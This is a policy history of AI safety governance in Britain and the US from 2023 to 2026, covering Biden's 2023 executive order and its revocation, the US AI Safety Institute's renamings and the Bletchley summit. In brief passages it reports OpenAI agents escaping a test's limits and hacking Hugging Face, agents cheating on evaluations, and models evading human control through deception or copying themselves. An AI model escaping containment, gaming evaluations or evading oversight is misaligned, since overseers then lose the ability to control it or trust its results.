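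Burnham's approach closely resembled Sunak's in 2023. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and was due to speak to Altman. Sunak had called in the heads of the same three companies. Like Sunak, Burnham offered an international meeting and voluntary testing for the companies. At his request, the institute published a letter to him from de Zoete and Burnikell. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model always does what its makers want. Advocates had been telling ministers this since before the taskforce existed, but this time the warning came from two public servants with three years of test results to draw on.

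Burnham said that the Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He did not say how much of it would go to the institute. He promised to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens the rules for essential services, extends them to data centres and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. The bill covers the organisations that might be attacked and the firms that run their computers, but it does not regulate the developers of AI models.

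In July OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In September Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after this. In November Burnham called for urgent international agreement, but the only bill the Prime Minister's Office named was the one on cyber security. More than two years after Labour promised binding rules, a company can still release its most powerful model in Britain without showing it to the institute.

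## Washington: the 2023 executive order on AI and its revocation

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. By then federal agencies had carried out more than a hundred of its instructions, and a good part of that work remained in place after the revocation.

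### How Washington opened

Few members of Congress had paid AI much attention before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, asked senators to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. In September the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing law. IBM later helped lead the lobbying against licensing.

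Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, thought his colleagues had to learn about AI before they could legislate on it. That autumn, working with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he held a series of closed forums where senators heard from company heads, researchers and critics. The opening in London had depended on one prime minister, while the one in Washington included senators of both parties and the White House, where Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, coordinated AI policy.

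AI safety advocates already had people in Washington. Their main funder, Open Philanthropy, had given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon is a nonprofit that pays the salaries of people with technical knowledge while they work in government, which a 1970 law allows. By the autumn of 2023, Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal each had a Horizon fellow, and Blumenthal's had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows had worked for two congressional committees and for the departments of Defense, Homeland Security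 and State.

The RAND Corporation, a think tank with a long history of defence research, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been CSET's first director and had then overseen technology and national security policy in Biden's White House. That April Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny at the White House, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. In September Alstott testified in the Senate, and the Republican senator Mitt Romney said that what he had heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

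Three new groups had also appeared within a few months, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, a Semafor article (Matsakis, 2023). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received Open Philanthropy money through another charity. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, funded by anonymous donors from technology and finance, said it had already met two dozen lawmakers. The founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation said he was funding it himself. Matsakis put Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI risk at more than $330 million. She saw all three groups as part of one tradition, although one founder had recently distanced himself from effective altruism. Association with that movement had become awkward in late 2022, when police arrested one of its biggest donors, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, for fraud.

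### What the critics said and how the network replied

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who attended Schumer's first forum, told Politico that a preoccupation with extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. She also thought a licensing system would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Two of the companies likely to benefit, OpenAI and Anthropic, had financial ties to Open Philanthropy or its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, objected to fellows working on subjects in which their funders had an interest.

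The people described responded to most of these points. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organisation had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He also said that rules aimed at the most advanced models would cost the largest companies most. Moskovitz said any profit from his investment in Anthropic would go to his philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it did not expect any particular worldview. The Senate offices that replied said senators made their own decisions, and Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI.

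The evidence about money and placements is strong, since much of it comes from grants and from Horizon's own website. The evidence that the network controlled policy is much weaker. Alstott and Matheny both wanted licensing, as did Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Congress never passed a licensing law, the obvious result if their network had taken over Washington. Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the supposed beneficiaries, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners".

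Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, gave another reason for doubt in January 2024. He told VentureBeat that officials had been working on the dangers of AI long before effective altruists came to Washington, and that anyone who thought those officials were being duped was wrong. Beall ran a company that sold AI testing to government, so he had a commercial interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to protect Open Philanthropy.

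Whether or not the articles exaggerated the network's power, they publicly linked advisers who had presented themselves as neutral experts to a funder and a set of beliefs. By January 2024, VentureBeat noted, members of Congress had raised concerns about a possible research partnership between RAND and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that develops technical standards.

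### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the advocates their main gain in Washington, a legal duty on companies to report to the government. It rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model".

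Companies had to report their current and planned training of such models and how they were protecting that work from attack. They also had to report who held the models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and how they kept them secure. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, companies were to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

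The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last example put the advocates' central worry into a legal definition.

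Nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for ability. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that state legislators later borrowed. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster whose machines were in one data centre, had fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would pass the 10^26 threshold in under twelve days.

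Under the order, a company had to report a model but did not need permission to train or release it, and did not have to stop if its tests went badly. The order's interim terms covered only tests the company had chosen to run. The government would learn more from the companies than it had known before, but it gained no power to act on the information.

Most of the order consisted of tasks for federal agencies, many with deadlines of 90 to 270 days. NIST had to write guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and red-team testing. The Energy Department had to build tools to test whether models could help people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The White House science office had to draw up a system for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and agencies that fund biology had to make its use a condition of their grants. Commerce had to study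 models whose weights anyone can download, and propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

Other sections dealt with visas for AI specialists, patents, small businesses, workplace surveillance and discrimination by algorithms. The order's eight guiding principles included supporting workers and advancing "equity and civil rights". It built partly on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, whose co-author Suresh Venkatasubramanian had dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as "speculative science fiction". The order therefore served both the network and its critics, and anyone who disliked either group's ideas had a reason to dislike the whole order.

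The executive order let Biden use powers that Congress had already granted, but he could not use it to create a licensing system, make developers liable for harm or set aside new money. He could only encourage the independent regulators, which are outside the president's direct control, to take part. Stronger measures needed a statute. More than 80 AI bills were before Congress in the summer of 2024, but TIME judged that none was likely to pass soon. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in the White House, told the magazine that legislation "would bring a lot more stability to AI policy".

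### The revocation

Soon after Biden signed the order, Trump began to signal on the campaign trail that he would get rid of it, according to Fortune (2024). The Republican Party included the promise in its July 2024 platform, which called the order dangerous and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

Trump kept his promise to revoke the AI order in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. The AI order was 59th on the list. The reasons given at the start concern diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and do not mention AI.

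Three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and his advisers had 180 days to write a plan for it. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything the advisers found in conflict with the new policy, but could keep the rest.

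| Part of Biden's order | Position in January 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs, test results and computing clusters | In force for a year; companies had reported; Commerce had proposed a permanent rule | Ended; federal arrangements in mid-2026 were voluntary |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | Commerce had proposed a rule | Instruction ended; an order on cloud services from Trump's first term was not on the list of revocations |
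| Safeguards for agencies' own use of AI | Two memoranda in force | New memoranda in 2025 kept most of the safeguards under another name |
| Technical guidance and tools for testing models | NIST had published guidance; the Energy Department was using its tools | Finished work; the 2025 plan also called for AI evaluations |
| Computing power for academic researchers | Pilot had supported more than 150 teams | Same aim in the 2025 plan |
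| Screening of DNA orders | System written; condition on research grants due to start in 2025 | Open to review before the condition took effect |
| National security memorandum on AI | Biden had issued it in October 2024 | Under review from the first day; Trump issued his own in June 2026 |
| Guidance on discrimination and workers' rights | Several departments had published it | Trump also revoked Biden's 2023 order on racial equity and told agencies to end diversity policies |
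| Studies, such as risk assessments for critical infrastructure | Complete | Nothing left to cancel |

The duty to report mattered most to the advocates, and it was the clearest loss. It had worked for about a year. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that companies had told Commerce about their test results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. Commerce officials would still know what they had learned, but the department could stop asking for more.

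The Commerce Department had begun to turn the reporting duty into a formal regulation. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes a proposed rule under which developers would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The department published the proposal in September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order and eight weeks before the election, and had not made it final when he left office. A new administration can repeal a final rule, but it must normally publish its reasons, invite comments and be ready to defend the repeal in court. Dropping a proposal is much easier. Goodwin and Jasper's advice to turn a short-lived alliance into a lasting procedure applied here almost exactly, but the officials ran out of time to finish the rule.

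The safeguards for agencies' own use of AI did much better. Biden's budget office had told agencies to name chief AI officers and to test any system that could affect people's rights or safety. Trump gave his budget office 60 days to revise this policy. Lawyers expected large changes, but FedScoop reported that the replacement kept the chief AI officers, their council and a special process for risky uses. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found that the new policy merged Biden's two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", into one, "high-impact". Agencies still had to test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and allow for human intervention. In *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one expert saw "more overlap than I expected", and another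 thought agencies would find one category easier to apply.

These rules had three advantages over the reporting duty. They told civil servants how to use AI, and Trump wanted them to use more of it. They had a Republican precedent in the order on trustworthy AI in government that Trump signed during his first term. And they had no organised opponents, because hardly anyone outside government had to comply with them.

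Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 revived some of the 2023 programme. According to the law firm Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, it included an "AI evaluations ecosystem". The House Science Committee (2026) noted that the plan matched many of a bipartisan task force's 2024 recommendations, including wider access to computing power for researchers and better evaluation of models. Republicans had supported both ideas independently of Biden's order.

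### Why Trump reversed it

Trump's staff chose which of Biden's actions to revoke, so the change of governing party does not fully explain why the 2023 order fell. Trump cancelled 78 actions in one afternoon, which did not require a view about AI. But the list included an order that Biden had signed on 16 January 2025, four days before he left office, so the staff had checked his final week. They left alone two others from that week, one on building AI data centres and one on cybersecurity that promoted research on AI and security. The law firm Wiley pointed this out two days after the revocation in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Trump cancelled the data-centre order only in July. He was evidently willing to keep an AI policy of Biden's for a while if it suited him, but the 2023 order did not. Britain had also changed its governing party six months before,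 without closing the institute.

The order's association with Biden made it a target. Adam Thierer argued, in the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, that Biden had politicised the subject by claiming so much authority for himself, and that this "derailed the bipartisan momentum" in Congress. R Street favours light regulation, and Thierer also disliked the order's contents. He has a point about the use of an executive order, since no Republican had voted for it and none had a reason to defend it. He is less convincing about Congress. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, called licensing "the wrong path" in an April 2024 interview because he doubted the danger, which is an objection to the policy rather than to how Biden had made it.

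Obernolte had by then spent months talking to IBM and its allies. In 2024, IBM and Meta led a loose campaign that included the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They tried to persuade lawmakers that AI was a business opportunity and that strict rules would help China. The campaign also persuaded some Democrats. Ted Lieu, who said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, said a year later that he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop.

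Some of the industry opposed the order. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, welcomed the prospect of repeal, TIME reported. In December 2023 Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, complained about attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D", referring to the computing threshold, and promised to support candidates who agreed with him. Trump said in June 2024 that "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million. The money may well have strengthened his resolve, but he had started to signal repeal months earlier. Lobbying better explains why the reporting duty on companies had no successor in 2025, while the rules for government did, than it explains the repeal.

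Supporters and opponents of the order both drew much of their language from rivalry with China. NetChoice warned of losing America's lead to China, and Trump's new policy aimed for dominance. In December 2025, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described Biden's policy as an attempt to "paralyze this industry". Biden's officials also wanted to stay ahead of China, and had cited the same worry to justify testing models and protecting their weights. The rivalry was real, but it did not settle which policy to follow, and each side used it to support what it already favoured.

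These pressures met little resistance. A June 2024 poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute found that 75 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible. The institute, one of the advocacy groups that Matsakis described, chose the wording, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Even if the poll was accurate, it did not measure how much the issue mattered to voters, and Fortune observed that AI was not a leading concern in that election. Republicans could therefore promise repeal with little risk of losing votes, and Democrats had little to gain by campaigning against it.

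Trump revoked the order because he opposed the policy, and his opposition most likely came from the Republican Party's general hostility to regulation, with encouragement from investors. He risked little politically because the advocates had no bloc of voters behind them, and he could act quickly because a president can revoke an executive order without Congress.

### Did the advocates need officials who knew little?

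In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that the AI safety movement's successes in 2023 came from shaping people's first encounters with AI. Politicians knew they were ignorant of the subject and urgently wanted someone to explain it. Advocates supplied respected experts, who could add their own policy proposals to a briefing the politician needed anyway. In his account, this stopped working once politicians knew more about AI, or thought they did. It also stopped working because the experts had acquired reputations, and an aide could find out in one search which side an adviser had taken in an earlier fight.

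Leicht added that the movement had no other source of influence. It had support in polls but no voters who put the issue first. It was close enough to the Democrats to suffer when they lost, but they had never adopted its cause and barely protested the order's revocation. Its demands required too much money and carried too much political risk for Congress to pass them quietly with votes from both parties.

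Much of the evidence from Congress supports him. Supporters and critics of the network both told Politico that it had grown because Congress and the agencies had too few people who understood technology. Zwetsloot said he looked forward to a time when programmes like his were unnecessary. Venkatasubramanian, a critic, feared that Congress would give the subject brief attention and then move on. Romney's fright and Lieu's second thoughts look like first impressions that faded.

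But Congress is also where the method achieved least. Advocates placed fellows, gave briefings and testified, but no law on advanced AI resulted. Their main gain came from the White House, where some of the people working on AI knew a great deal about it. Matheny and Alstott had worked there before the public had heard of ChatGPT, and Beall's account of the Pentagon suggests that expertise in the executive branch went back further still. The gain depended more on the president being friendly than on his knowing little about AI. Haas's idea of expert networks, some of whose members take official posts, fits it better than Leicht's picture of politicians hearing about AI for the first time.

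Britain's experience also counts against the first half of his argument, since three years of testing models did not make the institute's leaders less worried. In Washington, Trump's own government moved some way back towards testing in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that some tasks in an order Trump signed that June resembled tasks in the order he had revoked, although companies' participation was voluntary and the emphasis had moved from safety to security.

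The second half of the diagnosis, about reputations, holds up better. Leicht warned advocates against rebranding their existing agenda as security, because officials would notice that the people and proposals had not changed. Trump's budget office did similar rebranding in 2025, when it kept most of Biden's safeguards but renamed the category they covered, and few Republicans objected. They accepted the policy from their own side, but advocates who had worked with the Biden administration could not win the same acceptance by changing the label, because their ties to that administration now counted against them.

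## The US AI Safety Institute and its two renamings

The US AI Safety Institute stayed open after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The order had given NIST much of the work the institute later did, but it did not create or mention the institute. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, had set it up inside NIST and announced it in November 2023 during the Bletchley summit, so it could continue until another commerce secretary decided otherwise.

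The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. It has kept its place in NIST, its head of AI safety and its job of testing models. But a government body can survive a change of government and still lose its purpose if new officials use its staff and budget for something else. Its work can also move to another agency. Judging what the advocates kept in Washington therefore requires tracking the institute's functions as well as the institute itself.

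### A small office that relied on consent

The Commerce Department wanted the institute to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers somewhere to test for new risks and known harms. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House economic policy staff. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models do what their makers intend. He was also one of the best-known researchers who feared an AI catastrophe, so the advocates' concerns were well represented among the senior staff.

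In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the institute test major new models before and after release. This access did not depend on the compulsory reports under Biden's order, which went to a different bureau of the Commerce Department. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a new Anthropic model before its release. The institute also published two drafts of guidelines for developers. NIST still lists the joint test and the second draft among the centre's work.

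The institute has always had a small budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at about $15 million for 2026, counting half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and found that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. If the British institute employs about 100 people, as The New York Times reported, the American one has around thirty.

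Congress had not established the institute in law. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill to create a centre that would evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press. A month later more than sixty companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to put the institute into law before the end of the year. Congress did not, and the bill lapsed shortly before Trump took office.

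### Layoffs, a new name and Chinese models

Kelly left in February 2025. News outlets reported that month that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 employees who were still on probation, a status that covers a federal worker's first year or two and gives little protection against dismissal. Because the institute was barely a year old, an unusually large share of its staff were on probation, and one outlet expected the cuts to gut it. The institute survived the cuts, and Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026.

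On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the first renaming. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. NIST (2025) told its staff that the centre would remain part of the agency and be "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and research on commercial AI.

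Much of the work stayed the same. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows research policy, the centre would still write guidelines and make voluntary agreements with developers. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* adds that it would look for AI abilities that threatened national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and would work with the defence and intelligence agencies. Its new tasks were to assess international competition in AI and the spread of foreign systems.

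Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that had appeared in Washington in 2023, welcomed the change. Its statement, published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission and credited support from lawmakers, industry and the public. The group had campaigned for the institute, so it had reason to emphasise continuity, but its description was mostly accurate for about the next ten months.

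Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July, gave the centre more work, although Biden's officials had founded it and Trump's government had called Biden's AI policy dangerous. The centre had to work with leading American developers on security, and to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party propaganda, publishing the results where appropriate. The plan also proposed that the centre help lead a new body for sharing information about AI threats with operators of critical infrastructure, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted.

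The centre's best-known publications came out of this work on China. In September 2025 it reported shortcomings and security risks in several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. NIST records that the centre evaluated another, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. These reports gave Republicans a reason to value the centre that was unrelated to extinction. Senator Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, praised the centre for showing businesses which Chinese systems to avoid.

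### The White House takes over

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he lasted only four days. MeriTalk, relaying The Washington Post, reported that officials removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, a company the administration had quarrelled with over the military's use of its models. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction, but gave no reason.

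His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting head. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

Then, in early June, the administration told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on The Wall Street Journal. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction. Officials feared that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a fair reason to withhold technical details, but the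 British institute had published findings on Mythos in April.

The centre has stopped reporting publicly on new American models, but it still publishes assessments of Chinese ones. The Associated Press slightly overstated the change in November when it wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". In July the centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The centre has also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which came out in mid-June. NIST is still working on guidance, and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI increases people's abilities.

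Even the reports on China became narrower. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained to Lutnick that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). Trump's own Action Plan had asked for that work a year earlier.

The centre had little influence over whether companies could release their models. Transformer reports that in June the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The centre appears to have tested one of them days earlier, and officials briefed Fall on what the model could do, but the president's advisers and business leaders fought over the decision largely without him. Transformer is not a neutral observer, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. But part of its evidence is easy to check in the documents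 that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models, which listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from the American centre.

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), left the centre out. It let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models the new voluntary testing arrangement would cover, and gave Commerce only a consulting role through NIST's director. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order had assigned the centre's existing work to a new group.

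Control over the centre was also moving. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The report also said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. If that is right, the White House was already involved in running the centre when Cairncross ended the public reports.

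On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who would not give their names for fear of reprisals against current staff. Critics feared that political appointees would interfere in judgements on matters such as biological weapons, or would soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the public should be able to rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

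The second renaming hardly mattered by comparison. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order that made "super intelligence" the government's term for AI. By the next day NIST had retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence*, and NASA renamed a 2024 explainer *What is Super Intelligence?*. The centre got its third name in the same relabelling, so the change is not evidence of what anyone thought of its work.

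### What continued, what stopped and what changed hands

The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists six functions that closely match those from the first renaming in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre as it operated in late 2026 differs more from the institute that Raimondo founded.

| Original function | Position in late 2026 | Result |
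|---|---|---|
| Testing American models with the developers' consent | Tests go on; the NSA director decides which models the new arrangement covers | Testing continued; the main decision changed owner |
| Publishing the results | Halted in June 2026, apart from assessments of Chinese models | Mostly stopped |
| Writing voluntary guidelines | New drafts still appear | Continued |
| Working with other countries' institutes | Tested Kimi K3 with Britain; now also has to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation | Continued, with a conflicting task |
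| Authenticating AI-generated content and studying known harms | Not among the six functions | Dropped from the centre's remit |
| Direction by the Commerce Department | White House officials direct at least some of the staff | Changed owner |

The six functions do not name loss of control. They direct the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They mention "covert, malicious behavior" by AI systems only in connection with models from adversary countries, whereas Biden's order had treated an AI system's ability to evade human control as a danger in American models too.

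The staff still work on the subject. They have published research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of models, which at least touches on the advocates' concern. Some of the original purpose survives in their choice of research, but outsiders now learn much less about the results for American models. Advocates had wanted a government that understood the models independently of the companies. A few dozen officials still do, but they have little say over what happens to a model.

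### Why the centre was not closed

The staff's expertise helps to explain why officials kept giving the centre work, but it does not show that anyone in power thought the centre was indispensable. Transformer says that people in Washington widely regard the staff as some of the strongest technical talent in government, and few other civilian offices could have tested a DeepSeek model within weeks. But the administration put many of their jobs at risk in early 2025, removed a well-qualified director in 2026 and gave the NSA the central role in testing.

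The new name probably also helped. Lutnick disliked what he associated with "safety", and the change let him claim a reform while keeping the testing programme. Trump's budget office had done much the same with the safeguards for agencies' own use of AI. Yet Britain made a similar change without a hostile minister to satisfy. The new name could make the programme acceptable to Republicans, but it did not protect Burns, because they linked him with Anthropic, his former employer.

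The third explanation, that companies wanted a single federal contact, best fits the functions that were kept. These are the ones companies had most reason to like, including voluntary testing, voluntary guidelines and help against foreign regulation. Companies had asked Congress for a permanent institute in 2024, and Lutnick then defined the centre as industry's main point of contact. By 2026 the centre also had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In May the Commerce Department removed a description of those agreements from its website without explanation. A few days before the halt to publication became known, OpenAI called for the government to strengthen the centre.

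On this account, company support kept the centre open but could not keep it influential. When officials began to see the most capable models as weapons, the companies also had to deal with the Treasury, the NSA and the president's staff. None of the three explanations covers the support that came from the rivalry with China, which gave the centre work that a Republican senator and a Democratic congressman both defended. Neither needed to share the advocates' fears to do so. The small budget must also have made the centre easier to leave alone, since closing an office that cost $10 million a year would have saved almost nothing.

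### A second attempt at a law

Congress returned to the centre's legal status in 2026. Obernolte, who had dismissed licensing two years earlier, announced a plan to write the centre into law, as his bipartisan task force had advised (MeriTalk). The Great American AI Act, which he drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have authorised $100 million for it. Most Democrats would not accept the draft's provision overriding state AI laws, so the bill's supporters tried to pass parts of it separately.

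One of these efforts was the AI Security and Innovation Act. According to AIP, which tracks science legislation, members introduced it on 18 June 2026 with five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 to 0. Roll Call reported that the bill would rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and that the committee had put off possible changes to its funding. The bill would raise the centre's funding only to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some members thought it might belong in the Department of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote business could conflict with testing for danger.

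A law of this kind would stop a commerce secretary from closing the centre unilaterally. It would not have kept Burns in his post or forced officials to act on the centre's findings. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, expected it to let the centre do roughly what it already did, but somewhat better. The text also reflects the change of purpose since 2024. The earlier bill referred to evaluating the safety of AI systems, while the stated aim of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is American leadership in their "research, development, and evaluation".

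The bill had not become law by the autumn, when the administration gave the centre a different name from the one in the bill's text. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, as the 2024 bill did.

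## The international summits and the promises companies made

The testing institutes in London and Washington had staff and budgets, so a minister had to close one to get rid of it, but a country or company could abandon a summit declaration or voluntary promise by no longer acting on it. Sunak and Biden sponsored the most important of these commitments. Sunak left office in July 2024 and Biden in January 2025, and neither successor formally cancelled them.

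### From "safety" to "impact"

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They accepted that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were worried about misuse and losing control of models that do not do what people intend, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

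This gave the advocates more acceptance, in Gamson's sense, than they had ever had before. The United States and China both signed. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that Britain had also brought in countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, which belonged to none of the usual groups for discussing AI.

The signatories promised little, however. They agreed to study the risks together, develop national policies that might differ, and meet again in 2024. They "encouraged" companies to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous abilities. Not all the signatories shared the advocates' priorities. CSIS reported that delegates regarded current systems as "relatively easily controlled". In a speech at the American embassy in London, Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man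 to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

On the second day, ten countries, the EU and the leading Western AI companies endorsed cooperation between governments and developers on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group, which did not include China. Four of the big developers agreed to open their models to testers before release. Sunak, who founded the summit, was still prime minister when Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the British institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked his government whether voluntary promises were enough, officials replied that its latest agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

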